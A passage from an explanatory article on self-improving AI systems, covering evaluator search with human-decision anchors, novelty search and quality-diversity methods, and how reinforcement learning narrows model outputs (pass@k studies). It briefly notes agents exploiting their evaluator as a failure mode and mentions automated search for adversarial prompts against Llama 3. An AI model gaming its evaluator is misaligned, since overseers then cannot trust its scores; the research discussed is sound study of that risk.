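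The anchor alone did not remove every bias, and a reviewer can do well on it and still misjudge the papers that the search produces. In the main experiment, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was the most accurate on the human papers in the anchor, at 88%, but it accepted between 1.42 and 1.91 times as many machine-written papers as human ones.

Iacob and colleagues therefore added an adversarial pool, made up of the machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. They scored each new reviewer by

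Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is its accuracy on accepted papers in the anchor, p₋ its accuracy on rejected ones, and r the share of the pool that it rejects. Rejecting everything gives 0.5. A reviewer that makes no mistakes on the anchor but accepts the whole pool gets 0.75, so harshness alone doesn't win.

The reviewer that this rule selected was 80% accurate on the anchor, and it accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally strict with both kinds of paper, but equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which nobody measured. The rule also rewards a reviewer for rejecting every paper in the pool, including any that deserved acceptance.

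### What stops the loop from drifting

RQGM's main safeguard is its anchor, the human decisions that determine whether an evaluator gets promoted. Agents can rewrite the evaluator's instructions and code, but they cannot change those decisions. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that some ground truth has to remain or the search may diverge. RQGM still needs an outside metric, but it uses that metric to choose the evaluator, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine uses one to score the agents directly. This is an advantage when examples of good judgement are easier to obtain than a test for good work, as they are for scientific papers.

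Two later systems test how much of this outside check is necessary. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises a solver and a grader in alternate rounds, keeping one fixed while the other changes so that the effect of each revision is clear. The revisions use no reference answers, but by default DUET uses a labelled validation set to decide which versions to keep and when to stop. Gao and colleagues report comparable results without it. They also found that DUET produced better solvers than two methods that revise only the solver, even when those methods could use the benchmark's own evaluator.

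*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and used no labels until the final test. Its evaluator inspects what the agent produced, for instance by opening a spreadsheet and recalculating its totals. A separate, fixed reviewer compares the current evaluator's findings with those of a proposed replacement. The replacement takes over only if the reviewer prefers its findings regardless of which set is shown first. Lin and colleagues compared this method with a version of RQGM that had no labelled anchor, and with a search that had access to the benchmark's scores.

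| Method | Office workflows | Banking service | Professional documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, fixed evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| RQGM without a labelled anchor | 33.7 | 41.2 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Search guided by the benchmark's scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

Verify by Doing achieved about 70% to 90% of the improvement gained with access to the true scores. This supports self-supplied rewards more strongly than CoMAS does, because the tasks are more realistic and the evaluator gathers evidence instead of only reading an argument. Part of the improvement comes simply from making several attempts and choosing among them. In the office tasks, about 22% of the agent changes that the method accepted, not counting ties, made the result worse.

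The experiment also provides little evidence about drift over a long run, since the system adapts for only three rounds and then starts afresh on the next task. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent, the evaluator and the reviewer may make the same errors, in which case more checking by the same model would not help. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey of this research, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) list exploitation of the evaluator and diversity collapse among the ways such systems can fail. They recommend testing agents with evaluators that were not used in training and including points at which people can intervene.

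An anchor also has a drawback for open-ended work. Iacob and colleagues note that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to the distinctions it already contains. Suppose a reviewer began accepting an unusual kind of paper that conferences had mostly rejected. It would lose points on the anchor for each such paper, and RQGM would be less likely to promote it, even if the conferences had been wrong to reject those papers.

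## The view that fixed metrics misdirect open-ended work

Some critics argue that any metric chosen in advance can penalise good work of an unfamiliar kind, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor can, and that the problem gets worse as the goal becomes more ambitious. Their argument has four steps:

1. The route to an ambitious result passes through stepping stones that do not resemble the result.
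2. A metric that measures closeness to the result gives those stepping stones low scores.
3. A search that selects on the metric therefore discards them.
4. Selecting harder on the metric discards them faster, so more optimisation can put the result further out of reach.

Lehman and Stanley made this case in 2011 when they presented novelty search. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, but that push would lower a score based on how far apart the fingers are. They argue that good scores are harder to design for ambitious goals, because designers can reward the intermediate steps only if they already know what those steps are. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) argues more generally that any measure of similarity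 to a goal fixed in advance may be a "false compass".

Whether a fixed metric misdirects a search depends on the problem. If scores rise steadily along the route to the goal, selecting for higher scores leads to the goal. A search that uses a metric can also keep low-scoring designs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does. The critics therefore have to show that misleading scores occur in practice and that a search can do better by ignoring them.

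### A maze with a misleading score

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. They evolved these networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

Objective search scores a robot by how close it ends to the goal, ignoring any walls in between. A robot that stops in a dead end beside the goal therefore scores higher than one that gets halfway along the real route, and the search keeps refining robots that drive into the dead end. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

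Novelty search scores a robot by how unusual its behaviour is. In the maze, "behaviour" means only the robot's final position. The novelty of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over its k nearest neighbours μ_1 to μ_k

where dist is the squared distance between two final positions. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared. Here is an invented example with k = 3:

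| | Distance to goal | Distances to three nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a crowded dead end | 20 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Robot in an unexplored corridor | 60 | 10, 12, 14 | 147 |

Objective search would build on the robot in the dead end, while novelty search would build on the one in the corridor. As more robots reach the corridor, reaching it becomes less novel, so novelty search starts to favor robots that end up elsewhere. It checks whether any robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

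Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze, with random selection as a control.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and objective search about 56,000. On the hard maze, the gap between 39 successes and 3 is far too large to be chance. (A later passage of the paper gives objective search four successes, which changes nothing.)

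The hard maze is good evidence that selecting on a score can discard the stepping stones a search needs. It is weaker evidence that optimising harder makes results worse, because objective search did about as badly as random selection and Lehman and Stanley did not vary how strongly it selected. The medium maze also has dead ends near the goal, yet objective search always got past them and did much better than random selection.

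The result also bears on the archive view. NEAT protects diversity by grouping networks with similar structures and making them compete mainly with one another. Objective search used this protection and still got stuck, since networks with different structures can all drive into the same dead end. Similarly, an archive of agents with different code may contain little variety in what the agents do.

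Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to mislead. They did not design their second experiment, with a two-legged walking robot, to do so, which makes it better evidence about whether deception arises naturally. The obvious score is distance travelled, but early robots fall over, and one that falls a long way can outscore one that has begun to move its legs rhythmically. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, while those from objective search walked 2.9 metres on average and 6.8 metres at best. The average gain is much smaller than in the hard maze.

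### Where novelty search gets lost

Novelty search worked in the maze partly because the outer walls limited where robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search then reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective search reached it in 2 of 100, so following the score gave no advantage, and both methods usually failed.

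Novelty search succeeds less often in harder mazes, even with the walls in place. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 49 times on a medium maze and 48 times on a hard one, but only 39 and 24 times on two harder mazes. Mouret and Clune also say, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), that novelty search does not work well when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

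A large space of possible behaviours may not by itself be a problem for novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, there were vastly more possible behaviours, but novelty search did about as well as before. Easy ways to be different that give the search no useful information seem to be a bigger problem, and text offers a great many of them. A research proposal can be new because it is absurd, and a language model can write thousands more like it without the physics and walls that limit what a robot can do.

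Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than objective search. Nothing in novelty search pushes it to refine a solution once it finds one, and they suggest using an objective search to tune promising results.

Stanley had moved further from rewarding novelty by 2021, when he spoke at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the talk. Natural evolution does not directly detect and reward novelty, so Stanley looked for conditions under which variety would arise by itself. In one simulation, mazes evolved alongside robots that solved them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. Stanley also capped the number of robots that could reproduce by solving any one maze, so they couldn't all just solve the easiest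 one. Both populations became more complex and more diverse.

A minimal criterion is a rule that admits anything good enough. The DGM uses one for entry to its archive, but not for choosing parents. One workshop participant worried that minimal criteria and caps might still lead to convergence in the long run. Stanley replied that diversity for its own sake may not be the aim. Researchers want interesting solutions, and have used diversity as a stand-in because it is easier to formalise. Novelty is then also a proxy, and a search can presumably exploit it like any other.

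### Keeping the best design of each kind

Quality-diversity methods look for many designs that are both good and different from one another. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites is a simple example. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions along which designs may differ, such as height and weight. These dimensions form a grid, and the algorithm fills it as follows:

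1. It generates some random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the design there.
3. It measures the copy's performance and features, which determine the copy's cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or the copy outperforms the design in it, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy and returns to step 2.

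A slow, heavy robot never competes with a fast, light one, so it stays available as a stepping stone. A changed copy of one robot may also be the best design in a different cell, so progress on one kind of robot can help another.

In the earlier example of ten nearly identical agents and one unusual agent, the DGM picks the unusual one 9% of the time. If the ten belong to one cell and the unusual agent to another, MAP-Elites keeps only one of the ten, so it picks the unusual agent half the time.

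Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites also tends to find a better single design than searches that look only for the best one, though they call their data preliminary. Developers of score-driven systems have adopted MAP-Elites. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists Google's AlphaEvolve and Meta's search for adversarial prompts against its Llama 3 model as users. A researcher can therefore accept the point about stepping stones and still use a fixed score.

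Within each cell, however, the score still determines which design is kept. A stepping stone that shares a cell with a higher-scoring design is discarded, so its survival depends on whether the user chose dimensions that separate the two. The user also has to set the limits of each dimension. *A comparison of illumination algorithms in unbounded spaces* introduces versions that extend those limits as the search finds designs outside them, but extending the limits of one dimension, such as height, doesn't add another that the user left out, such as colour.

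Choosing what counts as different means choosing a metric, and Lehman and Stanley's experiments show that this choice can greatly affect the results. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs when they described a robot's behaviour by its final position, but in only 11 of 40 when they used its distance from the goal. Under the distance measure, robots in opposite corners of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so the search could overlook the useful one.

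Novelty search doesn't need a precise measure of difference. It still solved the maze consistently when Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into four large squares and treated all robots ending in the same square as identical. A rough measure of difference may well be easier to supply than an accurate measure of progress. But final position was an obvious way to compare robots because the goal was a position. Someone who wants original research has no comparable way of knowing which differences between proposals matter.

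### The critique applied to language-model agents

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to multi-agent systems built from language models. They object to simulations in which agents perform predefined tasks in closed environments and researchers judge them by narrow metrics. They argue that this suppresses innovation, and that researchers should let agents and environments change each other and welcome unpredictable results. Guttenberg and colleagues had already complained more generally that many machine-learning venues expect a new method to beat others on a fixed task and metric, which works against methods that produce varied solutions.

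The position paper by Chen, Badshah and colleagues contains no experiments. They argue partly from realism, because they want to simulate societies. Real societies change their norms and institutions, so a simulation with fixed rules leaves out part of what it should model. That is a good reason to avoid fixed tasks in social simulation, but it doesn't apply to an agent that repairs software.

They also end up proposing metrics of their own. The list includes the number of distinct states that agents discover, the rate at which new behaviours appear, agreement with externally defined social values, and Shannon entropy:

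H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the time that agents spend in state x. With logarithms to base 2, agents that divide their time equally among eight places have an entropy of 3 bits, the most that eight places allow. Agents that move between the eight places at random would score just as well. Chen and colleagues intend these measures for evaluation, alongside ordinary task scores, but a system that selected on entropy could settle on aimless movement.

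In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) also argue that current systems are too rigid, because they can adjust only within structures that people designed and can't invent new ways for agents to collaborate. At the most ambitious level the survey describes, a separate process evaluates, recombines and selects complete multi-agent systems from a population, across many tasks.

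Yet Qi and colleagues define evolution by performance. If J is a system's score on a task and S(k) is the system at generation k, they require

E[J(S(k+1))] ≥ E[J(S(k))]

where E is the average over a distribution of tasks. A generation that scores worse violates this condition even if it leads to a much better one later. The survey therefore accepts the critics' case for a population of designs but not their case against the metric. It classifies existing systems and does not test whether a population helps.

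Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) offer some evidence in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In each run, the agent chooses its own task, tries to solve it with code and file tools, and saves notes for later runs. No score determines which tasks it pursues.

The agent repeated itself anyway. When it failed to record a completed task, it often set itself the same one again. When its instructions encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files. Left alone over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to check for perfect numbers and squares. These are common programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's training data. The agent chose the most varied tasks when they encouraged it to record each task along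 with its actions and their results.

Nachkov and colleagues describe what they saw without giving counts, and one small model can't represent all models. Still, the narrowing they saw happened without any selection on a metric, and better notes reduced it. Critics could reply that earlier training had already narrowed the model. Nachkov and colleagues propose training agents to explore productively, perhaps by reinforcement learning, but that would require a reward for good exploration.

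### Evolution without a fitness function

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) tests what happens when an evolving system has no score to maximise. It uses an artificial-life platform without language models, in which simple digital organisms reproduce and mutate.

In Genesis, an organism must meet a metabolic requirement and stay within fixed resource limits. Survivors also compete on energy efficiency, resource gathering and the stability of their interactions. Genesis compares these qualities separately instead of adding them into a single score, so an organism loses only to a rival that is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A regulator adjusts the constraints to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable, and the system reintroduces old genomes from an archive when novelty falls too low.

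Sharma calls evolution "sustained" if, at the median, at least 10% of genetic changes last more than 500 generations. It is "open-ended" only if the organisms also keep growing more complex, measured by how hard their expressed traits are to compress.

With the fitness function removed completely, 7 of 12 runs met the lower bar. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 30% to 80%. Genesis did significantly better on this measure than four alternatives, including novelty search and MAP-Elites. No experiment met the higher bar. In every successful run, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on Sharma's scale.

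Sharma then let organisms alter their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical. In a control group, organisms incurred the penalty for releasing it, but the chemical never appeared. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, behaviour was equally simple in both groups. A short pilot that also protected new species from early competition showed some differences in genome size and number of species, but Sharma considers it too small to be conclusive.

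Genesis shows that evolution can continue without a fitness function, but also that removing one isn't enough to make a system open-ended. Part of the obstacle may be the metabolic cost, one component of which rises with genome length to the power 1.5, so doubling the length multiplies that component by about 2.8. Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws prevent further growth and plans to evolve the laws themselves, with simulated worlds reproducing in proportion to the complexity they sustain. That would bring back selection on a score, applied to worlds instead of organisms.

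### Evolving the objectives

Another response to the critique is to keep metrics, but use many of them and allow them to change. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) use language models to write reward functions and then train a separate policy on each. They tried this in a card-handling environment and with three simulated bodies: a cart that balances a pole, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah".

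Habitats tests every policy under every reward in the population. A reward and its policy survive only if the policy scores higher on that reward than every other policy and random behaviour. For example, if the policy trained to run also jumps higher than the policy trained to jump, Habitats removes both the jumping reward and its policy.

This rule removes rewards that a policy can't learn, but it can also narrow the population. In one card run, a policy trained on arithmetic patterns beat several specialists at their own objectives and displaced them. Later generations recovered the lost variety. A language model called the Planner helps restore variety. It receives all the test results, chooses which rewards to build on and describes the changes to make. A second model, the Mutator, writes the code.

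Bolouri and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst policy in the population gets 0 and the best gets 1. Specialist quality is the average score of policies on their own rewards. Behavioural diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of policies, based on their scores across all the rewards. With two rewards, policies scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 1, while policies scoring (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) are about 0.006 apart.

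The table compares Habitats with two simpler versions. Direct Mutation has no Planner, and Independent Generation writes new rewards without reference to existing ones. The results are averages over the four environments, with three runs in each.

| | Final quality | Final diversity | Average diversity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.853 | 0.383 | 0.336 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.822 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
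| Independent Generation | 0.747 | 0.155 | 0.190 |

Habitats ended with the most diverse population in all four environments, with no apparent loss in final quality. But its Planner receives the diversity score when choosing what to create, and the simpler versions have no such guidance, so Habitats was partly optimizing for the measure on which it scored highest. Each method also calculates diversity from its own rewards, so the figures don't share a common scale, as Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge.

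A better test is whether the evolved policies help with goals the search did not use. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card tasks in advance. For each method, they trained a controller to choose among 15 frozen policies, then compared it with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. With only 10,000 episodes of training, the controller using Habitats policies won 62% of these comparisons, compared with 53% for Direct Mutation and 47% for Independent Generation.

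The variety was therefore useful, although the lead over Direct Mutation was less than one task in ten and the comparison leaves out the resources used to evolve the policies. The choice of language model also had a large effect on diversity. In the card environment, final diversity with Gemini 4 Argon was 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the newer Flash model produced less variety than the older one.

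Bolouri and colleagues do not claim unbounded open-ended evolution, because the environments and the length of each run are fixed. Their method also depends on rewards that a program can calculate from cards or body movements. A language model could invent many objectives for a story or a research proposal, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the result met most of them.

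## Whether raising a pass rate narrows what a model produces

The critics' claim is easiest to test on systems that retrain their policy, because researchers can sample the same model before and after training. If training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256, the share of tasks solved at least once in 256 attempts, the model no longer solves some tasks that it used to solve occasionally.

### What the training objective favours

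Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, the best possible distribution under this objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare two answers:

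π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and receive rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.02, the exponent is 5, so the first answer ends up about 148 times as likely as the second.

| β | Odds in favour of the answer with reward 1.0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say the last value of β is commonly used. If a model judge scored two good poems 1.0 and 0.9, the gap might be noise, but training to the optimum would practically eliminate the poem that scored 0.9.

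Pass-or-fail scoring, by contrast, gives all correct answers the same reward. If the starting model gives one correct answer 15% of the time and another 1%, the ratio stays at 15 to 1 whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every good answer to have a high probability, though the correct answers are no more unequal than before training. The optimum also raises the total probability of a correct answer on every task the model could already sometimes solve, so pass@k on those tasks would not fall for any k. The formula alone therefore can't explain a drop in pass@k on the training tasks.

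### How sampling favours familiar answers

Real training uses only a few samples per question. With eight samples, the 15% answer appears at least once 73% of the time and the 1% answer 8% of the time. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified case in which training rewards a correct answer if it appears in the samples and treats it as wrong otherwise. They prove that the likelier of two correct answers is at least as likely as the other to gain probability, and call this selection bias.

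They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which more likely answers gain more probability. However, in their result, the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. The probabilities of correct answers become more unequal because of selection bias instead.

An answer that gains probability also appears more often in later samples, so the advantage can grow. How fast it grows depends on the algorithm. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, study STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. In their equations, the log of the ratio between two correct answers a and b changes at the rate

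(p_a − p_b)/ρ

where p_a and p_b are the answers' probabilities and ρ is the total probability of a correct answer. If p_a is 0.3, p_b is 0.1 and no other answer is correct, the rate is 0.5, and it increases as a pulls ahead. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with others sampled for the same question, has a rate of zero. But nothing in GRPO restores a ratio that sampling noise has shifted, so one answer can still crowd out the other over many updates.

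In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum of the training objective would have kept the two numbers in their original proportion. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred.

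### Gains at one attempt, losses at many

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards that a program can check. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained this way did better than their base models on a single attempt (pass@1), but that the base models caught up or took the lead when both had many attempts. They argued that RLVR had not extended what the models could solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined this argument in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

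They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times and sampling eight solutions per problem each time. The table shows its average scores on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, two harder problem sets it had not trained on.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes through the problems | 37.3% | 75.2% |
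| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Nearly all of the gain at pass@1 came in the first five passes, but about half of the loss at pass@256 came later, in what Chen and colleagues call overtraining. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it can concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours. By the end, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight made up 64% of the training, up from 16% at the start.

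These experiments used no KL penalty, which matters because researchers disagree about the penalty's role. *SAGE*, a 2026 training method, rests partly on the idea that anchoring a model to its starting behaviour can concentrate learning on strategies that already dominate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to narrow to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty only as opposing that pressure. The losses Chen and colleagues found show that narrowing can happen without a penalty, though a penalty might reduce or worsen it in other settings. Researchers also disagree about the penalty's mathematical form. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose alternatives to the usual reverse KL divergence, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty's strength and the relative sizes of the rewards matter more.

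A model that learns to solve some new problems could still have a falling average if it loses more than it gains. Chen and colleagues therefore tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks. The base model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and had never solved the other 265.

| | Newly solved after training | No longer solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 38 | 152 |
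| At least 2 correct attempts when solved | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 correct attempts when solved | 3 | 32 |

Many of these changes could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts could easily fail all of the next 256. If its ability had not changed, the chance of five successes all falling in one particular round of attempts would be only about 3%. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that training extends what the model can solve, but only three of the newly solved problems meet the stricter standard at the end of training.

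Another of their experiments supports that conclusion better. They updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, so training could only make the sampled mistakes less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's score on the harder benchmarks. However, the model could already solve some of those training problems occasionally. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight samples will be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that training need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from new abilities.

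Some of the gain at pass@1 may come from making better use of what the model could already do. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares training on task rewards with methods that only sharpen the base model's distribution, making its likely outputs more likely. On 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening at inference time could match training on task rewards at pass@1. But training the model to sharpen its own distribution was highly unstable, so task rewards at least provide a more reliable training signal.

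The number of attempts the base model needs to catch up also varies greatly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the GRPO-trained model was ahead with four attempts and behind with eight. In a comparison by Gai and colleagues, the GRPO-trained model stayed ahead until somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts. In both cases, training would help someone who wants a single answer, but a search that can make thousands of attempts and check them with a program might do better with the base model.

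### Training that keeps the range

If overtraining causes much of the loss, stopping earlier should help, and so should training less on problems the model already solves. Chen and colleagues tested both. Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates how much a higher success rate on each problem would improve pass@16. With eight samples per problem, problems with no correct samples get 67% of the total weight, those with one get 23%, and those with four or more get none. BBG also reduces the weight of rewards for correct answers to 0.3. This technique comes from earlier work, and the middle two rows of the table show it used alone. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

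| Version | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Reduced reward weight, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Reduced reward weight, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

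BBG raised pass@1 on every benchmark without lowering pass@256 on any. On three benchmarks, its pass@1 was a point or two lower than that of the full run using reduced reward weights. The large gain on AIME amounts to three of 30 problems, and each method had only one training run. Still, the comparison shows that pass@1 can rise substantially without narrowing what the model produces.

Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, gives unlikely correct answers a bonus and unlikely wrong answers a larger penalty during training. The aim is to spread probability among correct answers without encouraging random mistakes. They compared the method with GRPO, measuring both against the base model.

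| Attempts | GRPO minus base model | Differential smoothing minus base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Differential smoothing did slightly worse than GRPO at 64 attempts, but it never fell below the base model. On mathematics benchmarks, it did better than GRPO at both pass@1 and pass@64, leading by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. The trade-off seen in ordinary training therefore depends at least partly on how researchers use the score to update the model, and a system could keep the same pass-or-fail score while narrowing the model's outputs less.

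A simpler remedy, a bonus for randomness in all answers, works only on some tasks. Gai and colleagues found that it changed pass@8 as follows:

| Task | Average number of distinct correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Countdown problems require an equation that reaches a target using a given set of numbers, so they often have many solutions. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with variety helping most when many different solutions work.

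### Many routes to one answer, many answers to one question

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems with a single final answer. Losing a line of reasoning on such problems does harm only if the remaining ones fail to solve some of them. An open question may have several answers worth having, so a model that gives the same excellent answer every time has still lost the others. Pass@k can detect when lost lines of reasoning leave a problem unsolved, but not when a model stops producing other good answers.

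GX-Chen and colleagues tested a more open task by training Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a model judge, then giving it creative questions. Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward of good but unlikely answers so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.02, an answer 15 times less likely than the most familiar good one would need a bonus of only 0.054. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often.

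| Creative questions | Score from a second judge | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied, while the number of distinct answers hardly changed. MARA raised the judge's score and the number of distinct answers, though the latter increase is modest relative to the standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. It did not restore the variety of meaning. Whether training appears to have narrowed the model therefore depends on which of these three kinds of variety is measured.

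Board games offer a cleaner test because a program can list every optimal move. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi trained Qwen3-8B on four games related to tic-tac-toe. They used supervised training, in which the model imitates example moves and receives no reward. A better player should become somewhat less varied, since it avoids bad moves, so they calculated the greatest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. For a position with n legal moves, k of them optimal, and a model that plays an optimal move with probability p, the limit is

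H_max = h(p) + p · log₂ k + (1 − p) · log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p. With seven legal moves, three of them optimal, and an accuracy of 90%, the limit is about 2.1 bits. A model that always made the same good move or the same bad move could be just as accurate with only 0.47 bits.

The models' entropy fell well below the limit early in training, often before they had become very accurate. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because entropy estimated from only eight moves per position tends to be too low. The comparison between training sets is more reliable. The standard set gave one optimal move per position even when there were several, so the model learned to copy that move. Training on all the optimal moves preserved much more variety, and when the examples included written reasoning, accuracy on positions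 from the training set was similar. Much of the narrowing was therefore avoidable. Selection on a pass rate cannot have caused it, because these models were not trained to maximise a score.

Training can also narrow a model's answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models from three families on everyday dilemmas with two defensible answers, such as putting the individual or the group first, and consistently favoured one side. Under supervised training, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. Reward-based training had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model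 was weaker.

In most failures, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the view they had been told to take. Further training on that skill alone restored much of the lost ability. Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided on purpose, and they do not present it as typical of commercial models. Their result is relevant to open-ended work because a judge that consistently prefers one kind of answer would make training similarly one-sided, even if every answer it preferred was good.

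### What carries over to self-improving agents

Of the three leading designs, only CoMAS retrains its policy, using a form of policy-gradient training similar to the one that narrowed the range of outputs in Chen and colleagues' experiments. With CoMAS's drift penalty switched off, it would be reasonable to expect each agent's outputs to narrow somewhat, especially over a long run.

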